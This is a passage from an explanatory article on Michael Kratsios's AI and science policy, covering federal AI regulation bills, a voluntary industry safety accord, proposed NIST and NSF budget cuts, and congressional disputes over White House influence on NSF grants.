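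The draft did not persuade many of its critics. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, House members put audits and transparency reports for frontier developers into a separate bipartisan bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

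Obernolte said in January that his act would also write CAISI into law, and a House Science Committee bill from June 2026 would authorise it separately. Neither appears to have become law, so a future administration could still reorganise CAISI much as this one did.

The November elections changed the prospects for all of these proposals. Members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but the administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill, as Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

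For now, the administration is relying on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

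The accord is voluntary, which fits Kratsios's opposition to broad AI laws. It fits less well with his complaint in January that a few frontier models get too much attention, since most of the six companies in the accord build such models. The safety teams and auditors are also for the companies themselves, whatever their customers use the models for, so the accord is not sector-specific. The House bills would legally require audits, whereas a company can withdraw from the accord. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

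## How did he answer questions about cuts to research and staff?

Democrats argued in January 2026 that the administration could not carry out its AI plan while shrinking the agencies that would do the work. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the 2026 budget had cut NIST's funding by $325 million and was eliminating 500 jobs from its laboratory programme. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) noted that the cut was only a request, though Stevens spoke as if it had already happened.

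Stevens was also worried about the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that helps small and midsize manufacturers adopt new technology. NIST pays part of the cost, and the centres raise the rest from states and customers. She asked Kratsios to commit to making the partnership central to a national manufacturing strategy that OSTP was helping to update. He answered that the Commerce Department ran the programme and that he would love to learn more about it. In April the administration proposed closing the programme.

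Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked why the administration had cancelled a $285 million semiconductor institute in her district. The institute was using AI to improve chip manufacturing, which the AI Action Plan recommends. Kratsios said he didn't know any details and would try to get her an answer from the commerce secretary. He had not made the decision, but he had signed the plan, and he did not explain the apparent contradiction between them.

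### Firing technologists and hiring new ones

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who used to work at OSTP, said NIST had fired more than 400 employees and NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Meanwhile, the administration was recruiting for the US Tech Force, which borrows employees from companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir for limited terms and guarantees that they can return to their old jobs. He asked Kratsios how he reconciled the staff losses with the recruiting.

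Kratsios called them "separate issues". He said more than 35,000 Americans had shown interest in the Tech Force, and that agencies had to "right size" themselves for their legal duties and the president's goals. When Subramanyam asked why that meant firing 400 people at NIST, Kratsios said he was not familiar with those dismissals.

The Tech Force may well bring in good software engineers, but the 35,000 people had only expressed interest, and an engineer on a short assignment is a poor substitute for a scientist who has spent years learning to make one kind of measurement. Kratsios had told the same hearing that NIST should concentrate on the science of measurement, so it mattered what the 400 people who had left specialized in.

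Kratsios had a better answer on funding cuts. He told Brian Babin, the full committee's Republican chairman, that AI was the one area where the administration had kept proposed funding consistent while trying to shrink the budget. This defence did not cover the other sciences, and it applied to the 2026 request, the only one that existed at the time.

### Did he want to limit research money to Americans?

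Near the end of the January hearing, Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked what to do about Chinese students who train at American universities and then go home. Kratsios said OSTP would emphasise spending federal research money on American scientists with Americans working in their labs. He added that as agencies announced new funding, his office would make sure that "we're funding American students".

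He could have meant that agencies should recruit more Americans, or that they should refuse to pay anyone else. The second would be a major change for laboratories that employ foreign graduate students. McKenzie reported that it was unclear whether he was announcing a citizenship requirement, and OSTP did not respond when she asked.

### What did Congress do with the 2026 request?

Congress rejected most of the proposed cut to NSF. Agarwal's *House and Senate Begin Shaping Science Agency Budgets for Next Fiscal Year* reports that the administration had asked for $3.9 billion. Congress provided $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than in 2025.

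NIST's budget rose from $1,156.9 million in 2025 to $1,847.1 million in 2026, but $663.2 million of the new total was for one-time projects that members of Congress had chosen. Excluding those projects, the budget rose about 2 percent. The administration had wanted to cut it by 28 percent.

In January, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, predicted that the president would soon propose "another catastrophic" science budget. He told Kratsios he didn't need a reply. In his 2027 budget request, released in April, the president proposed nearly the same amount for NSF that Congress had just rejected.

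### What would the 2027 request cut?

The administration asked for $4.0 billion for NSF in 2027, 55 percent less than Congress provided for 2026. With that budget, NSF estimates that it would fund 7 percent of competitive proposals instead of 18 percent, according to the House Science Committee. Even in 2021, when the agency had more money, its director said it could fund only half of the proposals that deserved it.

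NIST's budget would fall by 54 percent, mostly because the one-time projects would end. The table below lists them separately from the agency's continuing work, in millions of dollars.

| Part of NIST's budget | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Total cut | One-time projects | Rest of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and standards | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 520.0 | 405.3 | 114.7 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 37.0 | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
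| Buildings | 385.9 | 87.8 | 298.1 | 257.9 | 40.2 |
| Total | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 993.2 | 663.2 | 330.0 |

Excluding the one-time projects, NIST's 2026 budget was $1,183.9 million, so the cut to its continuing work would be $330 million, or 28 percent. The 2026 request had also included a 28 percent cut, measured against the 2025 budget. More than half of the $330 million would come from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the programme Stevens had asked Kratsios to protect.

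NIST's AI work would get 34 new positions and $73 million, up $17 million. Nearly all of the increase would go to CAISI, whose budget would more than double to $27 million. NIST's quantum work would lose $28 million, although the administration also calls quantum technology a priority.

Kratsios's January claim that the administration had protected AI doesn't hold for all of the 2027 budget request. NSF, which pays for much of the academic research, would spend $655.2 million on AI research, less than it planned to spend in 2025. The AI budget would rise at the agency that mostly measures and tests AI.

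### The case for a "new golden age"

Kratsios testified to the full committee about this request on 22 July. He told members that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). But he spent much of his testimony on how the government should spend the money, a topic he had addressed the previous evening in a report, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026).

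The report is his answer to a letter Trump sent him in March 2025. It is also an attempt to replace *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush that led to the creation of NSF. Kratsios argues that American science has changed since then but the way the government pays for it mostly has not:

- Companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and universities combined.
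- Large increases in biomedical funding since the 1990s have not produced more major breakthroughs.
- Researchers spend nearly half their working time on administration, and some grants take almost two years to arrive.
- Review panels that need to agree tend to reject unusual ideas.

He mainly recommends favouring individual scientists over "legacy institutions", meaning mostly established universities. Agencies would offer more fellowships that students can take to the university of their choice, quick grants for urgent work, and long grants for exceptional researchers. A reviewer could use a "golden ticket" to back a proposal that the rest of the panel disliked. More money would also go to startups, independent research organisations and X-Labs, a new NSF programme for temporary teams formed to solve a particular problem.

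He also wants each science agency to run controlled experiments on how it awards grants. This is one of his best ideas, because nobody knows how well golden tickets or quick grants would work across a whole agency, and experiments could show which to keep.

The proposed cuts would make several of these reforms harder. If NSF funded only 7 percent of proposals, scientists would have to write many more applications for each grant they won and spend more time on paperwork. Reviewers with so little money to award might also become more cautious. Kratsios has not shown that better selection could make up for losing half of NSF's budget, though he could reply that it matters more when money is short.

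He also wants to reduce indirect costs, the share of a grant that covers buildings, equipment maintenance and administration. McKenzie (2026) explained in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* that a university with a 50 percent rate can collect up to 50 cents for each eligible dollar of direct research spending. Kratsios says the money supports bloated bureaucracies. AIP reported that Congress disagreed with this approach in the 2026 budget and told NSF and other agencies to keep using the rates they had negotiated for 2024.

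At the hearing, April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, said individual scientists "couldn't do their jobs" without what their campuses provide, according to MeriTalk. She thought the report changed "too much, too quickly" and feared that researchers with connections to the administration would get money ahead of those with better science. Babin welcomed the plan and said the federal government had too often judged success by how much it spent.

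### Which fields would gain?

The same day as the report, Kratsios and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, sent agencies a memo about their 2028 budgets, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). They told agencies to favour physics, chemistry, materials science, mathematics, computer science and engineering. These fields support the technologies the administration cares about most, including AI, quantum computers, fusion and robots. In biology, they told agencies to put basic work on subjects such as genes, cells and the brain ahead of the broader life sciences.

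Their reason is that the physical sciences and engineering have received a shrinking share of federal research money, while much of the growth outside defence has gone to the life sciences. They also argue that government should concentrate on basic research because companies have little reason to pay for work that may take decades to be useful.

This is a strong argument for basic research and against the 2027 request, which would cut NSF, the largest federal funder of university research in many of these fields, by more than half. The memo directs agencies to favour these fields within whatever budget they get. It does not promise to restore NSF's funding in 2028, so a field could receive a larger share and still have less to spend.

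### Where would the $5 billion come from?

On the morning of the July hearing, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. More than 15 agencies would contribute research awards and other support, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Kratsios called the mission the "crown jewel" of American AI for science in his *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2026).

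He told the committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, but he did not say which of their programmes would provide it. UIDP, an organisation that connects universities and companies, noted that Congress had provided only about $300 million for the mission. The administration had requested another $1 billion for 2027. Congressional staff worried that agencies would take the rest from programmes Congress had already funded.

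If they did, only part of the $5 billion would increase research, and the rest would change what scientists work on. That might still be worthwhile if AI makes those scientists much more productive. But Congress can't weigh the benefits against the losses until it knows which projects would lose money.

### Would the cuts help China?

Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed retitling the July hearing "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science in the People's Republic of China". In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities* (2026), she said China was increasing its research spending and recruiting scientists away from the United States while the administration drove them out.

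Her best evidence was a drop in PhD admissions. Citing the Association of American Universities, she said major American research universities had accepted 15 percent fewer PhD applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Admissions fell by 17 percent for foreign students and 13 percent for American students. If Kratsios's promise to fund American students was meant to get more of them into science, the drop in their admissions ran counter to that goal.

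Congress had refused most of the 2026 cuts, so smaller budgets probably do not explain the whole decline. Universities may have admitted fewer students because they could not tell whether grants would arrive or be cancelled. Lofgren made a similar point, complaining that agencies were cancelling grants midway and delaying others for months. She understated the president's requested cut to NSF for 2026, saying it was $3 billion when his request was more than $5 billion below the 2025 level.

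A Senate committee had heard opposing views on the threat from China the day before. Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's governing board, said the real threat was chronic underspending on NSF, not foreign PhD students, according to COSSA's *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology policy think tank, was more concerned about the number of Chinese researchers in American labs. Kratsios also fears China, but he wants to respond by making the research system faster and more focused. That could help the country compete in the fields he chooses, but the country would still need enough trained people to work in them.

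### Who decides which research NSF funds?

The sharpest dispute in July was over money Congress had already provided. Lofgren displayed a chart of how NSF prepares funding opportunities, which she said came from a source at the agency. One label read "Coordination with DOGE and WH take place outside of workflow". DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, which led many of the 2025 dismissals, and WH is the White House.

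Kratsios replied that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026). Lofgren then asked about reports that the administration was taking back nearly $1 billion from NSF's research divisions and that OSTP was behind a $1.5 billion project. She asked whether any of the $5 billion for Genesis came from NSF's existing funds. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the details and referred her to NSF. He added that the country should be more deliberate about tackling "grand challenges".

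Whitesides asked whether Kratsios really meant that nobody at OSTP had a role in approving individual grants, because Democrats had heard otherwise. Kratsios first said he was not personally involved, then that he was not aware of anyone at OSTP who was. After Whitesides reminded him that lying to Congress is a felony, he said flatly that no one at OSTP was involved in individual grant decisions. When Whitesides asked about decisions on groups of grants, Kratsios said he didn't know what that meant.

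Whitesides and Kratsios also discussed how slowly NSF was spending its money. Whitesides cited figures from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants, showing that the number of NSF awards had fallen 55 percent since 2024 and their total value 30 percent. Kratsios said the agency had to make sure its choices matched the president's priorities, but that he would do everything he could to get the money to scientists. This was one of his more helpful answers, though it also suggested that the administration's priorities were partly responsible for the delay.

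Two days later, Nature reported that $300 million had gone from NSF's mathematics and physical sciences budget to an OSTP-led programme called "Grand Research Challenges". In a letter to Kratsios on 6 August, Lofgren and Whitesides called it "incomprehensible" that he had not known about the programme at the hearing, especially since he had used part of its name. House Science Committee Democrats asked him to explain the programme, its funding and OSTP's role at NSF in a briefing by 14 August.

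The letter makes a good case that Kratsios avoided the question about money, but it does not prove that he lied about grants. Lofgren and Whitesides said OSTP was "certainly" influencing NSF's funding announcements, but only "potentially" some of its grant decisions. An office can decide what a programme is for without choosing who gets its grants, and Kratsios had denied only choosing the recipients. His denial would be false if, as a source told Whitesides, NSF had sent grants to OSTP for approval, but the Democrats have not published evidence of that.

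Lofgren had already said that diverting NSF's money to White House priorities would be illegal. Its legality may depend on whether NSF kept control of the $300 million and spent it on research Congress had authorised, or whether OSTP effectively took it over. There is no sign that OSTP gave the briefing or publicly answered the letter.

### Political review of grants

A rule proposed by the White House budget office would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, decide which proposals get federal money. This could make the distinction between setting priorities and choosing grants much less important. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised the rule.

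Kratsios defended the rule in July by saying that fewer researchers were proposing groundbreaking ideas, and he promised that NSF would still award grants on merit. Babin also supported the rule, because he thought the liberal lean of university faculty made academic reviewers biased.

Kratsios may be right that reviewers are too cautious, but an appointee with little scientific training is not obviously better at recognising a brilliant proposal. The golden tickets in his own report are a more convincing solution because they give the extra power to someone who understands the research. By autumn, AIP was reporting that approved grants faced extra reviews and delays, and that observers feared the administration was already introducing political review out of public view.

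NSF also began to adopt Kratsios's ideas. On 10 September its acting head, Brian Stone, announced that the agency would combine and simplify its funding programmes, use AI to speed up discovery and invest more in students and early-career researchers. Stone said the plan was consistent with Kratsios's report (*NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, 2026). The next day, Lofgren condemned the changes as "radical" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives*, 2026).

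### What can Democrats do in January 2027?

Congress had not settled the 2027 science budget by early December 2026. AIP reported that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, had proposed a modest increase for NSF, and that lawmakers faced an 11 December funding deadline. The outgoing Congress may therefore decide the amounts before Democrats take control of the House.

Before the election, Democrats on the Science Committee told AIP that they hoped to reverse the "damage" to science while working with Republicans on shared priorities. They have also been asking people who lost federal jobs or grants to contact them. In their August letter to Kratsios, they noted that they could not force him to testify because they were in the minority. The majority can issue subpoenas, so Lofgren could demand the documents and testimony about "Grand Research Challenges" that she failed to get in the summer.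 If Kratsios refused, the committee could end up in court over whether Congress can compel a close presidential adviser to appear.
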